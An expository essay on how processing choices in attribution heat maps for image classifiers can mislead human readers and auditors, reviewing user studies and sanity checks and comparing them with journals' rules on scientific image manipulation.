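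The best evidence about the effect of processing comes from the choices within each trial. All nine displays showed the same map from the same network, yet people typically accepted some and rejected the others. They favoured higher cut-offs, which shrink the highlighted area, when a map spilled over the object, and lower cut-offs, which expand it, when the map missed part of the object. A developer could therefore get people to accept either kind of map by adjusting the cut-off, without changing the model.

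The strip shows how far such adjustments can go. The overlap here is between the object and whatever pixels remain visible.

| Processing | Visible pixels | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Cut below 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut below 3 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.40 |
| Closing, then a cut at 1.8 | 4 to 10 | 0.57 |
| Cut below 2 | 4 to 7, 10 | 0.80 |
| Absolute values, opening, then a cut at 1.8 | 4 to 7 | 1.00 |

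The tag contributes 5 points to the model's output in every row.

Zhao and colleagues also built a prototype that predicts, for each slider setting, whether viewers will agree that the map fits. They offer it as a guide for designers and stress that it does not identify a best setting. But a developer who picked the setting with the highest predicted agreement would be tuning the display for plausibility.

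The participants judged fit rather than safety, and had little or no known background in AI. They also saw nine settings side by side, whereas an overseer usually sees one. In early trials that showed one display at a time, answers varied widely and depended heavily on display order, so judgements of a single heat map may be even less stable than these results suggest.

### Working out what the model used

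A person can judge fit without having any opinion about the model. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked people what the network relied on, which matters more to an overseer. They trained networks to recognise zebras, taxis and cucumbers in photographs with a word written across the bottom. In one network's training photographs the word always named the object, and in another's it was random. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture.

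Fifty people recruited online looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. One of their mistakes was a false alarm about the network trained with reliable captions, where they thought the caption mattered more although the network recognised taxis mainly from the picture.

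This experiment tested every step from the attribution method to the reader together, so it can't show which step failed. Kim and colleagues were also introducing a rival method, which scores how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a whole class. Its scores were a much better match for what the networks had learned, but nobody tested whether people would read them correctly.

A wider survey of the evidence is more encouraging about some tasks. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps and similar displays. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. (Many studies reported more than one result.)

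Maps most consistently helped people who were looking for faults in a model. These people were more likely to notice that a model relied on an artefact in its data, and better at predicting its mistakes on biased images. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants decided whether to recommend a model for sale. Maps made them less willing to recommend a biased model and more willing to recommend a normal one, although they did not completely reject the biased one. The maps helped people find shortcuts but not other defects, such as wrong labels in the training data.

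Müller explains this pattern by noting that a map shows where the model's evidence is but not how the model interprets it. A map can reveal a fault tied to a distinct location, such as reliance on a hospital tag. It did not help people understand why a network confused two similar species of fox, because the relevant features were in the same places on both.

When people had to classify the images themselves, maps rarely helped. Most of the studies that found a benefit compared maps with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Maps did help people learn to distinguish similar categories, such as closely related birds, and the benefit lasted into a later test.

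Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, and Müller did not exclude weak studies. The review also contains little about processing. Two of the studies varied how the same maps looked. Famiglini and colleagues compared colour schemes, and the other study found no difference between a heat map and a display that blurred the unimportant areas.

### Lay readers, clinicians, developers and auditors

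Most of this evidence comes from lay people, who were the participants in at least 62% of the studies in Müller's review. Six studies tested experts in the subject of the images, and four tested AI experts.

Maps have usually not improved clinicians' diagnoses. Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped doctors when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

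In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh analysed decisions by 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from MRI scans. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw the AI's prediction with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not.

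The researchers infer that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer, and the effect remained after they adjusted for each scan's difficulty. But a surgeon who had already reached the same answer as the AI would probably also find its map sensible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot separate these surgeons from those who took the AI's advice.

Studies of professional developers have mostly been interviews and surveys. In interviews that Müller reviews, developers said they used maps to form and test ideas about what a model had learned, and to notice when it relied on unreasonable parts of an image. Some stopped looking after finding one apparent fault in a few examples, so they could have missed others. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six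 found them moderately or significantly helpful. Only four had run a user study, and eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. The most common check, used by 15 people, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

None of these studies tested safety auditors, and Müller's review does not list them among its participants. Developers are probably the nearest comparison, because they also look for faults in the model. But developers can check a suspicion by running the model again, while an auditor may have only the displays a developer chose to provide.

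### Over-reliance on automated advice

Over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice even when it is wrong, was a familiar problem long before heat maps. In older studies of visual inspection, automatic highlights helped people when the system was right, but when it was wrong, people missed real targets and reported ones that weren't there.

Müller cites several studies in which heat maps increased agreement with the AI without increasing accuracy. Better-looking maps may not prevent this. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could lead people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Biessmann and Refiano suggest that the methods with the most usable maps may also be the most likely to make people repeat the AI's errors.

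Like Labarta and colleagues' comparison of colormaps, a more recent experiment changed only the display, not the model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people several kinds of visualisation, including heat maps, with and without a written explanation. A language model wrote the text from the picture and some background information, without querying the model that the picture was meant to explain, so the text was a cosmetic addition. With the text, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points and their trust in the AI rose by 0.26, both on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such visualisations gained the most.

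The text may have helped people read the pictures correctly. But Truss and colleagues measured how much people felt they understood, not whether they were right. The extra trust would be harmful if the model were defective.

Other recent experiments measured what people did with the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without a written explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations improved how appropriately people relied on the AI overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

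People may also read explanations instead of checking the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of software that recommends changes to nurses' shifts. When the software explained its advice, people spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan, but they accepted about as many recommendations as before. An overseer could likewise spend time on a heat map that would have been better spent on the X-ray. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people tended to rely on the AI more when they used its explanations and less when they used the underlying evidence. These latter findings are correlations, so people who already trusted the AI may have been more inclined to read its explanations.

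*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with language models in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people over-relied less when incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies. They apparently treated the inconsistencies as a warning. Smoothing a map or condensing a text can remove such inconsistencies, leaving the reader with one less reason to be suspicious. A cautionary caption may not make up for the loss, because in another experiment summarised in the same paper, with 400 participants, warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

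Simplifying a display can also create a false sign. In a small study in *SketchXplain* (2026), participants examined skin lesions for melanoma using heat maps and line drawings, and generally found the drawings more helpful. But one program, which reduces a picture to a few strokes, drew a lesion as if it were cut in half, and a participant took this as possible asymmetry, a standard warning sign of melanoma.

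### Should an explanation aim to be plausible?

Jin and colleagues argue that nobody should choose or tune an attribution method for plausibility. Every model makes some wrong predictions, and a change that makes all its maps more convincing also makes the maps for those predictions more convincing.

They prove that this limits how well a person and an AI can do together. Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$ and the person, working alone, is right with probability $h$, whether or not the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's answer with probability $q_1$ when it is right and $q_0$ when it is wrong, and otherwise gives their own. Their joint accuracy is then:

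$$T=a\,q_1+h\,\big[a(1-q_1)+(1-a)(1-q_0)\big]$$

If a map's plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, $q_1$ and $q_0$ both equal $q$, and the formula reduces to $T=qa+(1-q)h$. This lies between $a$ and $h$, so the pair can never outperform its better member working alone.

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and a person 80%, and the person uses their own answer whenever they reject the AI's. If the person accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the pair's accuracy is 90.5%, higher than either alone. If smoother, better-coloured maps make every answer more convincing, so that the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the pair's accuracy falls to about 85% and the person adds almost nothing. As Jin and colleagues point out, real people don't always either accept advice or ignore it, but the example shows why a general increase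 in agreement is a poor goal.

They also compared 16 attribution methods on brain scans. The methods whose maps were most plausible on average also had the largest share of misleading maps, meaning plausible maps for wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, since only a plausible map can count as misleading. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of plausibility.

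*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds the ethical objection that pursuing plausibility serves the developer's aim and undermines the reader's. A developer may want to persuade people that a decision is correct, but the reader of an explanation wants to understand how the model reached it.

A natural objection is that an explanation can't protect anyone if nobody can read it. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient, and that explanations are valuable only if people can understand and act on them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes plausibility among the desirable qualities of explanations because it helps people accept and interpret them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists plausibility as one of five criteria, and *A Theoretical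 Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) recommends aiming for both plausibility and faithfulness.

*Sensible AI* (2022) suggests that designers can't avoid the issue, because people tend to settle for an explanation that seems good enough. In its example, a model relies on a misleading correlation, and a radiologist may not make the effort to interpret the heat map accurately. That is a good reason to take plausibility seriously, but it supports Jin and colleagues' worry at least as much as it supports the reply.

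Jin and colleagues agree that people must be able to understand explanations, but deny that this requires plausibility. They imagine a network that distinguishes bees from flies using the flowers around them. A heat map over the flowers would puzzle most people. If a caption named the flowers as the evidence, the explanation would still be implausible, but anyone could see what the network was doing and that it was doing the wrong thing.

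This answers most of the reply, which defends legibility. A map is legible if viewers can tell which areas scored highly, and plausible if those are the areas they expected. The two usually go together when the model is sound, but if the model relies on a shortcut, a clear and faithful display should look implausible because it shows high scores where viewers don't expect them. On the strip, making the tag easier to see makes the display more legible and less plausible. Morphological opening has the opposite effect because it removes the tag.

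Jin and colleagues think plausibility can be a useful warning signal if maps tend to look less plausible when the model is wrong. In their earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 attribution methods, so a plausible map was weak evidence that the model was right. They suggest also showing the model's second most likely answer with its own explanation. If both explanations look equally convincing, the reader has reason to doubt the first.

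## Testing whether a display misleads

Five tests can help an auditor tell a misleading display from a good one, since looking closely at the display isn't enough. Several of them involve running the whole pipeline, from the attribution method to the finished picture.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the display with the raw map | Scores that processing hid, moved or reordered | Faults in the map itself |
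| 2. Run the pipeline on networks with random weights | Displays that look convincing whatever the network has learned | Displays that depend on the network but describe it wrongly |
| 3. Train a network on a planted shortcut | Displays that fail to show a known fault | Shortcuts unlike the planted one |
| 4. Vary the display settings | Conclusions that depend on one choice | Faults that all the settings share |
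| 5. Show readers the raw and processed versions | Processing that leads people to wrong conclusions | Anything missing from both versions |

### Comparing the display with the raw map

This test needs only the array of scores behind the picture. The auditor calculates coverage, the share of the total attribution that remains visible, and the rank correlation between the raw and processed scores. For the rank correlation, software replaces each score with its position in the order from lowest to highest, with ties sharing their average position. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in the raw map and $r_i'$ in the processed one, and $\bar r$ is the average rank, the correlation is:

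$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)(r_i'-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i(r_i'-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that processing kept the order of the pixels, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Processing of the ten-pixel strip | Coverage | Rank correlation | Largest score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 3 | 100% | 0.99 | None |
| Cut below 3 | 71% | 0.84 | 2 |
| Three-pixel average, zeros beyond the edge | 100% | 0.02 | None |
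| Absolute values, then opening | 65% | 0.22 | 5 (the tag) |

Neither measure is enough alone. Averaging leaves everything visible but scrambles the order, so readers need to know that the display shows neighbourhoods instead of single pixels. Clipping scores nearly perfectly on both measures, even though the tag no longer stands out from two of the object's pixels. The cut at 3 and the opening have similar coverage, but only the opening hides the tag. An auditor should therefore also report the largest hidden score and its location.

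### Running the pipeline on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If the software produces much the same picture for this network as for the trained one, the picture is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test of attribution methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the attribution map with the original after each step. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

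Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that gives sharper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

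#### How absolute values change the result

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still recognisable, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they took absolute values. If they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

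In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already identified this problem in an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They examined its results for handwritten digits, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network, and these shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Even two arrays of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

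When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' absolute scores fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the image, because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, and the brightness is the same for both networks. The correlation fell to zero when they kept the scores' signs. The sum of the scores also approached zero as they randomised the network, but a viewer could not see this because the software stretched every map to the full range of colours.

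Suppose a random network gives the strip the scores 0, 1, 0, −3, −2, 4, 2, 0, 0, −5. Their rank correlation with the original scores is only 0.06, and they sum to −3 instead of 13. But they differ from the original scores only in the signs of pixels 4 and 10, so a display of absolute values looks the same for both networks. An attribution method can therefore pass the randomisation test while a display built on it fails, so an auditor needs to test the finished display.

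#### What the critics found

Later critics agreed that a map should depend on the model, but questioned what the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a single digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps even if the attribution method is sound. They designed tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. An auditor should use images like these, which contain several prominent objects, only some of them relevant to the task.

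Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test measures change. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Binder and colleagues prove that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible result, because patches of noise never resemble one another. The test therefore favours noisy methods, whereas the ROAR benchmark favours blurred ones.

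Binder and colleagues also show that a good attribution map should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever weights the upper layers have. In their experiments, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at identifying regions whose removal changed the output, although it does worse on the randomisation test. They conclude that nobody should rank attribution methods by this test alone. An auditor should therefore randomise every layer and treat a changed map as a minimum requirement, not a sign of quality.

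*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to these checks: averaging over several samples to reduce noise, and replacing the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on how the researcher generates the random weights, so an audit report should state how they were generated.

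#### How many random networks?

A single random network might resemble the trained one, or differ from it, by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the dead-salmon brain scan, recommends a formal comparison with many. The auditor chooses a number $T$ that measures how convincing the result is, calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones, and works out:

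$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with } T\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible $\hat p$ is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

For a heat map, $T$ could be the share of visible attribution that falls on the object. Suppose this share is 90% for the trained network, and 3 of 20 random networks score at least as high. Then $\hat p = 4/21 \approx 0.19$, so the neat highlight is weak evidence that the network learned to rely on the object. The random networks' maps must go through the same thresholds, filters and segmenter as the trained network's map. This matters most for region redistribution, because its outlines come from the image.

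The paper's experiments show how much the baseline matters. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but when the researchers compared BERT with 100 randomised copies, no layer was statistically distinguishable from them. Much of the information was already in the words of the review and survived a pass through random layers. The last layers of another language model did pass the test, representing the locations of places clearly better than randomised layers did.

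*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists less drastic baselines, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network. Each tests something different, so the auditor should report which one they used. The idea also applies to language models' feature pages. The paper cites work in which a standard feature-extraction tool found apparently interpretable features in a transformer with random weights.

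### Planting a shortcut

A more demanding test uses a network with a known fault. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks with ones that relied on one of three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured the similarity between maps with SSIM, and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

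| Maps compared (hand X-rays, hospital tag) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

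High values are good in the top row, where they mean that the map shows the fault, and bad in the other rows. The methods highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the normal network did not use it. Guided backpropagation scored best at detecting the tag and worst on false alarms.

These results apply only when somebody already suspects the tag and has tagged images to test, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On untagged images, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two networks, so the fault left some trace. But Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. A real auditor usually has no normal version of the network to compare against, and a slightly unusual map of a hand gives them no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

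The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map can show that the background matters, but it can't show that the network is responding to the blur, whatever colours or threshold are used.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

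To test a display, an auditor can train two networks with the same design as the one under audit, one normal and one faulty, and confirm that the faulty one relies on a tag in the images. The auditor then runs tagged and untagged images through the pipeline and keeps both the raw maps and the finished displays. If the raw maps show the tag but the displays do not, the processing hid it. If neither shows it, the attribution method is at fault, and changing the display settings will not help.

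Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the shortcut predicts, since a map for another class may not show the shortcut. The auditor should also vary the shortcut's size and position. Even then, the test is fairly easy to pass. Adebayo and colleagues' faulty networks relied heavily on the tag, and a network that relies on a natural shortcut only some of the time may be much harder to catch.

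### Varying the display settings

A developer shows one display, but other reasonable settings might have given a different impression. The auditor can run the software with many combinations of settings and count how often the conclusion changes. This takes little compute when the settings only control cosmetic steps.

Combining three ways of handling the sign, four filters and four cut-offs gives 48 displays of the strip. The software handles the sign first, then filters the scores with a window of three pixels, then hides every score whose size is below 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the strongest remaining score. The table shows at how many of the four cut-offs the tag is still visible.

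| Filter | Signs kept | Absolute values | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, edge value repeated | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, zeros beyond the edge | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Opening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tag is visible in 33 of the 48 displays (69%). It is the brightest pixel in only 24, because it is not the brightest in any display in the bottom two rows.

The pattern is more useful than the percentage. Without a filter, the tag is visible at every setting, so an auditor who receives a display without a tag should first ask about smoothing. The percentage depends on which displays the grid includes. Opening leaves only pixel 5 visible when the signs are kept, and nothing when only positive scores are used. Nobody would publish those eight displays, and excluding them raises the percentage to about 83% (33 of 40). A developer could raise it further by adding more unfiltered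 displays. The auditor should therefore choose the grid before seeing the results, and list the settings that change the conclusion.

The same problem affects numerical scores for explanations. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied alignment scores, which measure how well a map matches an area a person has marked. They varied the scoring formula and the form of the marked area, which could be a full region, its boundary, a box or a point. They also calculated each score both from the original attribution and from only the pixels that passed a threshold.

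For each of four attribution methods, the researchers ranked the four forms of marked area by how well they matched the method's maps. Thresholding the maps changed the top-ranked form for one method on each of two datasets, two methods on a third dataset, and three methods on a set of lung scans. For the lung scans, the agreement between the rankings with and without thresholding was −0.17, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

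Karagoz and colleagues also tried ten thresholds, from the strongest 1% of pixels to all of them. Scores that depend only on the location of the peak hardly changed, scores based on overlap changed moderately, and scores based on distance changed most. They recommend reporting how much a score changes across thresholds alongside any thresholded score. They warn that a high alignment score does not establish faithfulness, so a score that is stable at every threshold may still measure only plausibility.

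### Showing readers both versions

The tests so far can show that processing changed a picture, but not whether the change misleads anyone. To test that, the auditor has to show readers the raw and processed versions and record what they conclude. Some of the networks should have a planted shortcut and some should not, so that the auditor can count both missed faults and false alarms.

Each reader should see only one version of any image, chosen at random. Neither the readers nor the person running the session should know which networks are faulty. Readers should be asked what the network relied on, not which picture they prefer. The raw version also needs colours, so the auditor should use a plain colormap with a stated scale. Readers will not always answer more accurately with the raw version, since an unprocessed map can be as hard to read as the fireboat's.

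Readers should also not know what kind of shortcut to look for. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. They warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For a faulty network, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of a heat map.

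A comparison like this needs more readers than most studies of clinicians have had. If 70% of readers would find a shortcut in the raw version and 50% in the processed one, the study needs about 90 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Asking each reader about many images helps less than it seems to, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

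### When the map itself is wrong

A display that reproduces its map perfectly can still mislead, because the map may be wrong about the network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a network that could not use the bottom of an image. Late in the network, where the picture has become a grid of 14 by 14 cells, they permanently set all connections from the lowest nine rows to zero. The remaining cells still respond to some of the picture below them, so only the bottom 24% of the image cannot affect the output. The network's first choice of label was still correct for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% without this change.

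The researchers then made images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the unusable area, and measured the map's strength there relative to the whole map. The correct value is 0.

| Method | Relative strength in the unusable area |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM applies each grid's weight to every cell, including cells the rest of the network ignores. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero if the cell has no effect. An auditor looking at the Grad-CAM picture would conclude that the network used both objects. Comparing the display with the raw map would not reveal the mistake, and neither would the randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passes.

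*Feature salience* reports a more general problem. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. The networks in the first condition used the shortcut, and their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

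The maps should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more for these networks than for the others. But all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance under every condition. Whether a test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector and mostly reflected how much the watermark stood out in the image.

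This result undermines the use of a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut. However, the researchers took absolute values before measuring importance, the same step that made trained and random networks look alike in the randomisation test. Signed maps might separate the networks better, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

An auditor can adapt the experiment to a single network by adding a conspicuous mark to several images and running the network on them again. If the output hardly changes but the display highlights the mark, the display is probably highlighting it because it stands out visually. *Feature salience* points out that a network may process an uninformative watermark in order to discount it, so a highlight on the mark is not always a mistake. But it would still be wrong to read the highlight as evidence for the label.

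## What journals' rules on image manipulation permit and forbid

About a decade before heat maps of image networks became common, cell biologists had to decide which cosmetic changes to a picture are acceptable, because much of their evidence is photographic. A Western blot, for example, shows the proteins in a sample as separate dark bands, and a darker band means more of that protein. Anyone with image-editing software can darken a band or erase a smudge in seconds, so many journals now have rules about such changes, and some check figures before publication. Most of these rules can be applied to heat maps, though some fit badly.

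### How one journal began to check its figures

The *Journal of Cell Biology* began accepting electronic submissions in December 2001. Within a year, its managing editor, Mike Rossner, raised the problem of altered images with readers in *Figure manipulation* (2002). Tompa's *Finding the false* traces Rossner's concern to an early submission whose PowerPoint images were unusable. Rossner found alterations while reformatting them, and the journal began to screen every paper it accepted.

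The journal's publisher sets out the current version of its rules in Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies*:

- Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature of an image.
- They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance, but only across the whole image and without erasing or misrepresenting anything in the original, including the background.
- They must disclose nonlinear adjustments, such as changes to gamma, in the legend or the methods section.
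- They must put dividing lines between pieces that come from different gels or exposures.
- They must supply the original data if a figure is not clear enough to screen.

The first rule covers tidying as well as cheating. An author who erases a faint band because it looks like contamination breaks the rule, even if the band is contamination. It might instead be a real protein that another scientist would recognise. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, bases its policy, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*, on the journal's policy.

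In the early years of screening, Rossner estimated that about 20% of accepted papers had at least one figure the authors needed to remake. Most authors had made the changes innocently and could supply an acceptable version. The Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*, a briefing on image manipulation, reports inappropriate editing in up to 25% of papers and withdrawn acceptance in about 1%. The journal withdrew acceptance only when four editors agreed that the manipulation called the paper's conclusions into question. The editors did not investigate whether the author had meant to deceive.

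### What screening has found

To estimate how common such problems are, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, checked 20,621 papers by eye for images that appeared more than once while supposedly showing different things. The papers all mentioned Western blots and were published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. The researchers found duplicated images in 782 of them (3.8%).

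Of these papers, 230 used the same image twice unchanged, which is easy to do by accident. Another 356 reused an image after shifting, rotating or flipping it. The remaining 196 contained alterations, such as bands or groups of cells copied within a picture. Bik and colleagues could not establish intent, but they judged that at least half of the problematic papers had features that suggested deliberate manipulation.

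The *Journal of Cell Biology* had the lowest rate, at 0.3%, and the highest was 12.4%. This difference is the best evidence that screening works, but it comes from comparing different journals, not one journal before and after it began screening. Journals with a higher impact factor tended to have fewer problems anyway, and Bik and colleagues raise the possibility that authors with doctored images avoid journals known to check.

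Their survey also excluded the closest equivalent of a polished heat map, "beautification", which means patching over a stain or smudge in a part of the blot where no band of interest is expected. They considered this poor practice, but not necessarily a sign of inaccurate data.

A more recent screening programme did look for one kind of selective editing. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of checks at the 15 journals of the American Society for Microbiology. Software looked for duplicates, and specialists confirmed its findings and checked for other alterations. Of 2,627 accepted papers, 410 (15.6%) had a problem. Duplicated images appeared in 248 papers, unacknowledged splices in 125, and enhancements applied to only part of an image in 37 (1.4% of those screened).

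The society screened 2,627 papers, and 248 is 9.4% of those. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead divide 248 by the 6,416 papers they give as the total accepted, which yields 3.9%, and conclude that duplication is no more common than in the 2016 survey. Even 9.4% doesn't show that duplication has increased, because the software can find repeats that a person would miss, and the society also counted images reused from earlier publications.

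The share of papers with image-related problems varies widely with the literature examined. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a 2025 investigation of research on one type of stroke, found problems in 40% of papers. It also lists rates from other studies, which range from 4% to more than 25%.

#### Whether authors changed their behaviour

Screening seems to have improved published papers more than submitted ones. Rossner told Chemistry World that Bik's later figures were very consistent with those he had publicised for years. This somewhat surprised him because his journal had been open about its screening. He also noted that most journals had no such programme.

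*Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-month trial at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, then one of the microbiology society's journals, in which 12 of 83 accepted papers (14.5%) had image concerns. The society's later figure of 15.6% is almost the same. The trial was small and the checks differed, so the comparison is only a hint, but it gives no sign that authors had become more careful.

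Written advice without checks may achieve even less. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* examined 580 papers from leading journals in three fields for basics such as scale bars, explained colours and legible labels. The share of papers whose image-based figures all met every criterion was 16% in physiology, 12% in cell biology and 2% in plant science. The criteria measure clarity rather than honesty, but a heat map without a colour bar would also fail them.

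Early checks also save work. At *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, fixing a problem took staff about 30 minutes before publication and six hours afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues give averages of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards.

#### Carelessness and fraud

A common objection to screening is that it catches careless authors more easily than dishonest ones. The publishing industry's guidance, which Elsevier quotes, acknowledges that screening can miss severe misconduct by people trying to hide information. Consistent with this, Bik and colleagues' 2018 study found duplicated images in 59 of 960 published papers, and they thought most came from mistakes in preparing figures. The journal corrected 42, retracted five and took no action on the other 12.

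Rossner argues in *How to Guard Against Image Fraud* that his journal's screening could have caught part of the fraud by Woo-Suk Hwang, who fabricated results on human stem cells. Some deliberate frauds involve crude image editing that leaves traces, but a competent forger can avoid leaving them.

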